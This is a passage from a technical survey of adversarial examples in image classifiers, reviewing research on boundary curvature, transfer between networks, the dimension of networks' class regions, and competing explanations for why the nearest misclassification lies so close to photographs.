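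- Along a positively curved direction, the frog score rose whichever way the image moved, until the network labelled nearly any picture a frog. In one example, a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes became a frog.
- Along a negatively curved direction, the frog score fell and frogs lost their label.
- Along a flat direction, no score changed much over a wide range.

The curve of the frog score had nearly the same shape for every image but started higher or lower. The network seems to add up contributions from different directions, and these contributions seem to depend little on the rest of the image. That would explain why a perturbation made for one image works on others.

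To find out which directions matter for accuracy, Jetley and colleagues kept only each image's components in a chosen subspace. In many cases, relatively few strongly curved directions were enough for nearly normal accuracy, while the same number of flat directions was of little use. Adversarial perturbations from three methods, including universal ones, had most of their length in the same useful subspaces. When the researchers confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found short perturbations only if the subspace was also useful for classification.

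Jetley and colleagues obtained nearly the same ordering of directions without measuring curvature, by collecting *DeepFool* perturbations from many images and finding the directions that accounted for most of their variation. This leaves some doubt about whether curvature causes the vulnerability or only accompanies a steep response to certain patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on LeNet, random perturbations from the curved subspace worked better across images than those from the subspace of perpendiculars, which supports curvature as the cause. But Jetley and colleagues measured classification and attacks on individual images, so the two results are not directly comparable.

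If the same directions serve both purposes, removing some of them should reduce accuracy and leave the network vulnerable along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this with 2,000 ImageNet images and AlexNet. They shrank each image from 227 pixels a side and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail, and lengthened the original *DeepFool* perturbations to make up for what this step had removed:

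| Reduced size | Accuracy | Labels changed, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels seems to block two thirds of the attacks and reduce accuracy by about two percentage points. Doubling the length of the perturbations removes most of that protection, and even at ten times their original length they average only about 2 per cent of the length of the image. These perturbations were designed for the network without the resizing step, and an attack designed for the combined system succeeded with shorter ones.

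The overlap is between whole subspaces, some with hundreds of dimensions. It shows that the useful and the vulnerable directions lie in the same small part of pixel space, but not that each adversarial direction helps the network classify images.

### Perturbations that fool a second network

An adversarial perturbation made for one network often fools another, an effect known as transfer. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports transfer between all six of its ImageNet networks. The ℓ∞ perturbation made for VGG-19 changed at least 53 per cent of every other network's labels, and the one for GoogLeNet changed 39 to 46 per cent. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, some networks were more vulnerable to a perturbation made for a different network than to their own. Several leading directions were nearly the same in the curved subspaces that Moosavi-Dezfooli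 and colleagues calculated for LeNet and NiN, far more than would be in two random subspaces.

Tramèr and colleagues counted how many of an MNIST image's orthogonal directions transfer. Between fully connected networks, 24.87 of the average 44.28 directions also fooled the second network. Between convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 did. (The clipping of pixel values affects these figures as well.)

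Yet random perturbations from the space that an image's directions span fooled the second network far more often, 89 per cent of the time for fully connected networks and 63 per cent for convolutional ones. The gradient-aligned construction may explain the difference. With 15 directions, each has only about a quarter of the gradient's full effect and may barely cross the first network's boundary, while a random mixture of them without negative weights has 80 to 90 per cent. If Tramèr and colleagues mixed the directions this way, the mixtures would go well past the first network's boundary and could also cross the second network's boundary if it were farther away. The low count for convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that their boundaries face in different directions.

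Tramèr and colleagues compared models more directly by measuring the distance from an image to each model's boundary in a fixed direction. The difference between two models' distances is the distance between their boundaries in that direction. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point with a different label. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, which they trained on MNIST and on a collection of malware.

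For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. In the adversarial direction on MNIST, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from a second neural network's boundary. A perturbation of length 1.96 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attacks used perturbations of length 5. When the second network was adversarially trained, the average distance between the boundaries rose to 0.63, which was still too small to stop transfer. The exception was perturbations made for the support vector machine, for which the boundaries were much farther apart. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way their implementation handled multiple classes.

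### When transfer fails

Models may share vulnerable directions because the data favour them. Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation for MNIST 3s and 7s without using any model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and moved every image along it, towards the other class, by a length of 4. The digits stayed easy to read, sometimes with a faint ghost of the other digit. Accuracy fell for all four types of model:

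| Model | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The accurate linear and quadratic models trained on this dataset all had to respond to the difference between the class averages, so the same shift transferred across them and fooled each one to some extent.

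Two accurate but fragile models don't have to share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in the same digits and allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel indicates the class on its own, so a linear model can't use them. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

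On the original digits, gradient perturbations of length 4 had transferred between linear and quadratic models more than 60 per cent of the time. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but by different perturbations. An ordinary gradient perturbation fooled only the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic one. Fooling both required adding the two perturbations together. Transfer therefore depends on models learning similar features, which fragile models don't always do. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether this happens with any real dataset.

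## How much of pixel space each class occupies

Measurements of the decision boundary usually search outwards from a photograph for an error, but Salvatore and colleagues ask which inputs, photographs or not, a network would confidently assign to a given class. They argue that in standard models each class extends through nearly all the dimensions of pixel space, so every image lies close to every class.

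### Sampling what a network calls a cat

For each class c, Salvatore and colleagues define the network's perceptual manifold as all the points x in the pixel cube for which

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the softmax confidence in c. "Manifold" usually suggests a curve or surface, but this is just a region. The one for "cat" can contain photographs of cats and also static that nobody would call a cat.

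To sample from this region, they

1. draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives coloured static;
2. take a step along the gradient that raises the logarithm of the confidence in the class;
3. move any value that has left the valid range back to 0 or 1;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until the confidence exceeds 0.9.

The search does not limit the size of the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to a million samples. Some robust networks required adding momentum or noise to the search, and the search never succeeded for two combinations of network and class.

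### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of samples spreads over different directions. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

With three eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1), or 2. The samples vary in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because most of the variation is in one of them. The ratio would be 3 if all three eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if only one were non-zero.

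The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a set from the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second-nearest neighbour, r₂. For samples from a d-dimensional set, the probability that r₂ is more than μ times r₁ is μ^−d. For example, the probability that r₂ is more than twice r₁ is 1/2 in one dimension, 1/8 in three, and about one in a million in 20. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios r₂/r₁. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the high values as lower bounds.

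### Results for standard and robust networks

They compared the samples with natural images of the same classes. Besides ordinary classifiers, they tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, network's class | Two-nearest-neighbour, natural images | Two-nearest-neighbour, network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
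| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 | 21 to 23 | at least 412 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not given | not given |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | about 150 or more |

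Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if a network's class has hundreds of times as many dimensions as the photographs, it must contain exponentially many inputs that people would not put in that class.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the perceptual manifold for a caption is defined as the set of images whose similarity to that caption is at least 0.6. The captions included "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. The manifolds for both had the same dimensions, and all the samples looked like noise. Photographs that match a simple caption typically score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. The result therefore describes images that CLIP scores far above typical photographs, which the threshold excludes.

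The main comparison covers 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to just over 70 per cent at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. More robust networks tended to have a lower average class dimension by both estimates, although none had been trained to reduce this dimension. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

Salvatore and colleagues also looked at individual samples. In a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy, every sample looked like noise, and the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, samples from three classes were recognisable: horse (with a ratio of 140), dog (133) and deer (80). A network with 60 per cent robust accuracy also produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of around 300. They call these cases "sparks of alignment", and found them only in the lowest-dimensional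 classes of the most robust networks.

### Why a high-dimensional class would be close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to connect dimension with distance. The class is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional pixel space, and its centre is a random point in the pixel cube. They ask how far another random point is from the ellipsoid.

The difference between two random values between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/6. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing reduces that difference, so these directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. If R is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes, the expected squared distance is about

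(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

with the second term counted as zero if R is larger than √(d/6).

Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they had estimated for a standard network's class. That makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the formula gives:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | First term | Second term | Expected squared distance |
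|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 510 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 0 | 262 |
| 2,500 | 95 | 1 | 97 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The simulation agrees with the formula at low dimensions but levels off at about 50, not the formula's 11. The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, which leaves out the ellipsoid's short axes, where a random point extends furthest beyond the ellipsoid.

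In this model, a random point is about as far from a class with few dimensions as it is from another random point, but it is much closer to a class with nearly all the dimensions. If the same holds for networks, a picture of a dog is close to both the "cat" and "truck" regions because each region extends in almost every direction, leaving few directions in which the picture could be far from it.

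However, the model doesn't extend to distances as short as those at which adversarial perturbations work. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, four times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows. Starting from photographs, Paiton and colleagues typically found a standard classifier's nearest error at a length slightly more than 0.1.

High dimension alone doesn't ensure closeness in the model either. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, nearly the same as a 250-dimensional ellipsoid with long axes. The expected squared distance drops to 50 only if the semi-axes are about as long as the distance between random points in the cube.

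### Full dimension and small volume

Strictly speaking, every network's perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, because a network's confidence changes continuously with its input. If an image has a confidence of 0.95, every valid image within some small distance of it also has a confidence above 0.9, so the region around it extends in every direction that the pixel limits allow, however robust the network is. The values of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how samples spread, not how many dimensions the regions have.

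The participation ratio can be much smaller than the number of directions in which samples vary. For example, if samples have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.001 in each of the other 3,062, they vary in all 3,072 directions but have a participation ratio of about 17.

The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who recognises a photograph of a cat also recognises it with faint random noise added, so the set of images that people call cats has full dimension too. The table compares a network's whole class with the photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of the images people would accept as members of that class.

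A high participation ratio also doesn't imply a large volume. A cube half as wide as the pixel cube has a participation ratio of 3,072 but fills only about one part in 10^925 of pixel space. No input can have a confidence above 0.9 in two classes at once, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each occupies at most a tenth of the cube. A small region can still be close to almost every point if, for example, it consists of thin sheets running through the whole cube, but then its closeness depends on its shape as well as its dimension.

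### The influence of the starting noise

The sampling method may account for much of the highest estimate. Each sample is its starting static plus the change the search made. For the networks with the highest dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared length of this change was close to zero, so the samples were still nearly pure static. Static has the same variance in every direction, which gives the highest possible participation ratio.

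Simple calculations suggest that the standard network's samples closely match pure static. A million images of static would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite, and the network's classes had about 3,060. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate for the same static would be a little under 500 by a rough calculation, and for the network's classes it was at least 500. The variance of a random pixel value is 1/12, or 0.083, and the eigenvalues for the network's samples cluster around 0.1. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, whereas natural images have much more power at low frequencies.

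The starting distribution matters even in principle. If every search began from the same plain grey image, ordinary gradient ascent would always end at the same point, so there would be no spread to measure.

It is still remarkable that a standard network will confidently call almost any static a cat after a tiny change. But in that case the short distance explains the high participation ratio, so the ratio isn't independent evidence of why the distance is short. A search that makes only small changes keeps the spread of the static, while one that makes large changes can lose it. Some relationship between dimension and distance would therefore appear across the 18 networks anyway, although Salvatore and colleagues present it as a successful prediction of their theory.

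Their paper partly addresses the choice of starting point by repeating the search for the "truck" class from natural images of other classes and comparing the distances with those from static. Across networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and those from natural images were consistently slightly shorter. This supports using static to compare how far networks' classes are from photographs, but it doesn't show what the participation ratio would be if all the samples started from photographs.

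They also tested the effect of sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, warn that all existing measures of this kind, including the participation ratio, are sensitive to the number of samples. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratios had levelled off by a million samples. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were still rising, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, but the order of the networks stayed the same throughout. For full-size images, the participation ratios of CLIP and the standard ResNet-50 had not levelled off, so their reported values are lower bounds. More samples would make these values stable but wouldn't remove the influence of the starting static.

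### One threshold for differently confident networks

For a standard model, a confidence threshold of 0.9 includes typical photographs. Robust networks are much less confident, even on images they classify correctly, so the same threshold excludes typical photographs and includes only inputs that the network scores higher than most real examples of the class.

A network's confidence can change without any change in its robustness. In a network with two classes, a confidence of 90 per cent requires the top score to lead by about 2.2. Doubling both scores leaves every label and the decision boundary unchanged, so robust accuracy stays the same, but an input that had a confidence of 75 per cent now has 90 per cent. The perceptual manifold therefore grows, and a search that starts from static can stop sooner, with more of the static's spread intact.

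Part of the difference between standard and robust networks could therefore come from how confident they are. Salvatore and colleagues justify the 0.9 threshold on the grounds that it is well above the usual confidence of robust networks and comparable to that of standard ones, which makes the test stricter for robust networks. The comparison would be fairer if each network had its own threshold, set so that the same share of its correctly classified test images passes.

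The evidence across the 18 networks is also correlational, and the networks differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as in robust accuracy. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes and check whether robust accuracy rises. Input size may also matter, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open why larger images are easier to attack.

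### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

Two of the three researchers had already measured the same kind of region differently. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through pixel space, each passing through a training image from another class. They searched each slice for a point where the network's confidence in the target class was high, and increased the dimension of the slices until the search typically reached 50 per cent confidence.

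The method relies on the rule that two flat spaces in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. So if slices need s dimensions to reach a class, the class has an effective dimension of about D − s. For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension was more than 3,000 for every class.

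Because the slices passed through photographs, this is better evidence than the participation ratio that a high value doesn't depend on static. Fort and colleagues also tried other starting distributions and found no effect. But the result is weak evidence of how close the class boundary is to the image, because the search had no distance limit. If the boundary were flat, nearly every line through the image would eventually reach it, so the class would have an effective dimension of about 3,071 whether the boundary was near or far.

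However, networks that were more robust to random noise or common image corruptions had higher-dimensional classes, as did wider networks and those trained on more data. Training on random labels lowered the dimension. Averaging several networks was the only change tested that both improved performance and lowered the dimension.

These results are evidence against a general rule that better or more robust networks have lower-dimensional classes. They don't directly contradict the later results, because Fort and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy under attack and the two papers define dimension differently.

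The two papers also disagree about natural images. For a CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260, while Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. The lower figure is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance within a class. This means the participation ratio can't be higher than 98/0.9², or about 121. If 260 were right, the most robust networks, at about 250, would already match natural images on this measure.

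### Whether robust networks draw classes where people do

A network's class could have a similar dimension to the set of images people would assign to that class, yet lie in a different part of pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues tested this by comparing the main directions of variation among samples from the network's class with those among natural images. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

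In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures that robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed about. For each picture, two of the four classifiers confidently chose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. The generator kept the pictures looking like objects rather than static.

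The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because each picture compared two classifiers and every answer matched exactly one of them. A classifier that shared people's categories could still have scored about 86 per cent, but all four scored about the same. People agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's answer at least 85 per cent of the time.

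Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer estimate of how often classifiers ordinarily agree with people, because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81.3 per cent between two people. This supports the claim that even highly robust networks put many inputs in classes that people wouldn't choose.

It gives less support to the idea that robustness and human-like categories improve together. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people significantly more often. All 17 were among the most robust available, so the comparison leaves out standard models, where the differences in dimension are largest. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's labels only within a small distance of its training images. Most of pixel space lies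 outside that distance, including nearly all the static that Salvatore and colleagues started from.

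## Competing explanations of why the boundary is so close

In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the nearest error is typically at an ℓ2 distance of slightly more than 0.1 from a photograph, and at least 50 orthogonal directions lead to errors. The linear-sum argument does not explain why training makes the class scores so steep. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of pixel space, the networks themselves, directions along which photographs never vary, and the patterns that networks learn. These explanations predict different numbers of adversarial directions, and they differ on whether those directions should be related to the wrong class.

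### Concentration of measure

In a high-dimensional sphere or cube, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If images spread through pixel space in the same way, any classifier that makes a few mistakes has a mistake close to nearly every image, whatever its architecture or training.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search that never left the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random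 points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit for any classifier. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. For a given error rate μ, the errors stay farthest from typical points if they all lie in one cap, cut off by a flat boundary. The average distance to the nearest error is then about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

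which is the flat-boundary formula for errors in noise with σ = 1/√n. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent allows an average distance of about 0.10, and one in ten million allows about 0.23. In three dimensions, a cap with 1 per cent of the area is a small patch around the pole, about 1.3 from the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues found that networks with a measurable error rate came close to this limit. But the limit applies only to distance. An error region shaped like a single flat cap reaches it, and greedy search would find only one adversarial direction there, so concentration doesn't explain a count of 50. Concentration also doesn't make errors inevitable. A simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly when it had unlimited data. When it had a million training points, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, although random tests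 still found no errors.

The main objection is that photographs aren't spread out like points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found a flat boundary that cuts off 1 per cent of MNIST digits and lies 6.59 from the digits on average. A convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7 per cent, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors to be five times as far away as this network's were.

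### A bound for images in the pixel cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of valid images. It applies to any class whose decision region fills at most half of the cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

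This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues to the published exponent. U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. The proof starts from the decision regions of the other classes, which together fill at least half of the cube. All but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of those regions. Because the density of the class never exceeds U, at most U times that fraction of its images can lie farther away.

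For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 per cent. The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the bound. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by about two thirds of an intensity step on average.

The strength of the bound depends on U. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class spreads evenly over a cube half as wide as the pixel cube. The density U is then 2^3,072, or about 10^925, and the bound gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the pixel cube.

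Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions alone don't lower the limit on robustness. If each MNIST pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the limit on a perturbation's ℓ2 length grows by a factor of b, so the limit per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks roughly followed this rule, while standard networks became more vulnerable as the digits grew. Networks for CIFAR-10 were also far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have almost the same number of coordinates. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of photographs, which spreads each class more widely.

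### The same pictures at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the density assumption on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators. They shrank each picture to several sizes, so that the content stayed the same while the number of coordinates n changed. Then they fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and calculated

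λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the smaller size, a λ of 0.80 means the class fits in about one part in 10^1,067 of pixel space. At that density, the bound by Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π, or 0.25, a root-mean-square change of half the full range. Successful attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.26 to 2.6 steps per value.

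The box is only a rough estimate. To get at least 30,000 images per class, the researchers flipped, cropped and otherwise altered the originals, and the resulting images may cover less of pixel space than the real class does. This hardly matters, because λ would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to apply to such attacks. A robust classifier might exist if the classes are strongly localised, but they must also be far enough apart.

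Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, the three datasets and four image sizes (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side). For each network, they measured the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. This change almost always shrank as resolution rose. Among the most robust networks at each size, it fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for generated pictures.

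The total length of the perturbation need not fall. A picture with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one with 64, so the length falls only if the mean squared change falls more than 39-fold. For a classifier of seeds built on CLIP, it fell tenfold and the length nearly doubled:

| Pixels a side | Coordinates | Mean squared change | Root-mean-square change | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
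| 64 | 12,288 | 1.74 × 10^−6 | 0.34/255 | 0.15 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 9.02 × 10^−7 | 0.24/255 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 3.66 × 10^−7 | 0.15/255 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.73 × 10^−7 | 0.11/255 | 0.29 |

The lengths are based on the assumption that the researchers measured each change at the picture's own size, before CLIP resized it to 224 by 224. For a standard ResNet-50 that identified image generators, the mean squared change fell about 130-fold at higher resolution, while the length fell only from 0.29 to 0.16. The claim that higher resolution makes images easier to attack therefore applies to the change per pixel, and the ℓ2 length needed can increase with resolution.

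Choosing the wrong class in advance adds little to the length of the perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to these targeted attacks. If every decision region fills at least a share V of the cube, reaching a chosen region takes an extra length of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), regardless of the number of coordinates. For ten equal regions, this is 0.86. The bound relies on the same density assumption, and 0.86 is several times the untargeted lengths in the table, so the measurements are more useful. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change averaged 2.2 to 3.9 times as much for a targeted attack as for an untargeted one, which makes the perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest target class, the perturbation was 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The ratio was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for seeds and food, but not for generated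 pictures.

### Networks with random weights

Untrained networks can also be fragile, so fragility doesn't come only from what networks learn. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 95 per cent, one gradient step of constant length reverses the answer of a two-class convolutional network with random Gaussian weights. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen much from one to the next, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU itself), and input values no larger than 1 in absolute value.

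The proof combines three facts about a typical random network:

- the score at the original image is no larger than some constant a;
- the gradient there has length at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout, and following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. None of these constants grows with the number of coordinates d. If most coordinates aren't close to 0, the image's length grows as √d, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the image's length, times a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The earlier paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU and layers of any width, but its perturbations are longer than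 necessary and its proof gives no way to find them.

If the gradient hardly changes near an image, the boundary there is almost flat. Greedy search should then find one short adversarial direction in an untrained two-class network, and any others should be much longer. Trained CIFAR-10 networks have 50 adversarial directions per image, the first ten at similar distances, so training must add the curvature. An obvious objection to tracing the fragility to initialisation is that an untrained network has not learned any correct classifications for a perturbation to change. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that gradients away from the training data drift back towards their initial values, in which case some of the original fragility would survive training.

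### Networks that use too little of the image

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks base their decisions on a small part of the information that separates the classes. Its simplest example has d random training points in d dimensions, each with its own label and normally distributed coordinates. Any two points are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearest training point can therefore withstand any perturbation shorter than about half that distance, which is 39 when d is 3,072.

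Now suppose a network outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class. In the linear case, the score for a class can depend only on the part of its point that is perpendicular to the other d − 1 points. This part typically has a length of about 1, while the whole point has a length of √d. An attacker needs to change only this part and one other component, so a perturbation of constant length is enough, however large d is.

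This predicts a few special directions, one for each compressed feature, rather than many unrelated ones. The weak point is the condition on the outputs. If each linear score were the dot product of the input and a training point, it would be about 3,072 for the right class and roughly −55 to 55 for a typical wrong one, and the classifier would be about as robust as the nearest-point rule. The example is fragile because the condition forces the wrong scores to be exactly 0. Gao and colleagues defend the condition by reporting that its predictions match networks trained in practice, and they extend the argument to some non-linear networks.

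Even where a robust classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent it. If every image of one class is at least 2ε from every image of the other, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest image is correct under any perturbation shorter than ε. Li, Jin and colleagues proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network may need a number of weights exponential in the number of dimensions to do comparably well on new images. This can happen even when a flat boundary classifies all the unmodified images correctly. If the data vary in only k dimensions, the number is exponential in k. These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether photographs are among them. The result also gives no reason to expect errors in any particular direction.

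### Directions off the data

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than pixel space allows. By the nearest-neighbour estimate, the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along about 20 dimensions and hardly vary along the other 3,050 or so. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the number of leftover dimensions the codimension. Training fixes the labels of the photographs but does little to constrain the labels of points beside them, so a high codimension leaves many directions in which a boundary could be close. If this explanation is right, the perturbations should look like noise, and each image could have thousands of orthogonal ones.

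High codimension leaves room for errors but doesn't guarantee that a network will make them. Nor is it necessary for errors, because Gilmer and colleagues found them on a sphere, which has a codimension of 1. The enlarged digits are also hard to reconcile with this account. They have about as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images and are simpler, so their codimension is probably higher, yet the networks that classified them were much less vulnerable.

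Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting model is more specific about where the boundary goes. Suppose images have two values, a and b. In one class a is 1, in the other it is −1, and b is always 0. A classifier with the score a puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from every image. The score a + 10b classifies every image just as well, but its boundary is tilted and passes about 0.10 from each image. Nearly all of the shortest perturbation is then a change to b, which is the same in every image. The tilted boundary is still flat, so greedy search would find one direction for each pair of classes.

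*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes how training could produce such a boundary. First, the boundary quickly moves close to the low-dimensional surface on which the images lie. Then it slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across is almost perpendicular to the surface, which would explain why perturbations are tiny and look like noise. A perturbation that stays on the surface has to be larger. Shamir and Melamed report supporting experiments on synthetic and natural images. In the simplest version of the model, though, only one direction off the surface reaches the boundary within a short distance. To produce 50 such directions, the boundary would also have to bend around the image in many other off-surface directions, which the model allows but doesn't require.

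If perturbations merely push images off the data, they should contain nothing that helps to classify ordinary photographs. That prediction can be tested.

### Learning from perturbations alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that many perturbations alter patterns that do predict the class but that small changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive (or zero) after an attacker has made y·f(x) as low as possible within the budget. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

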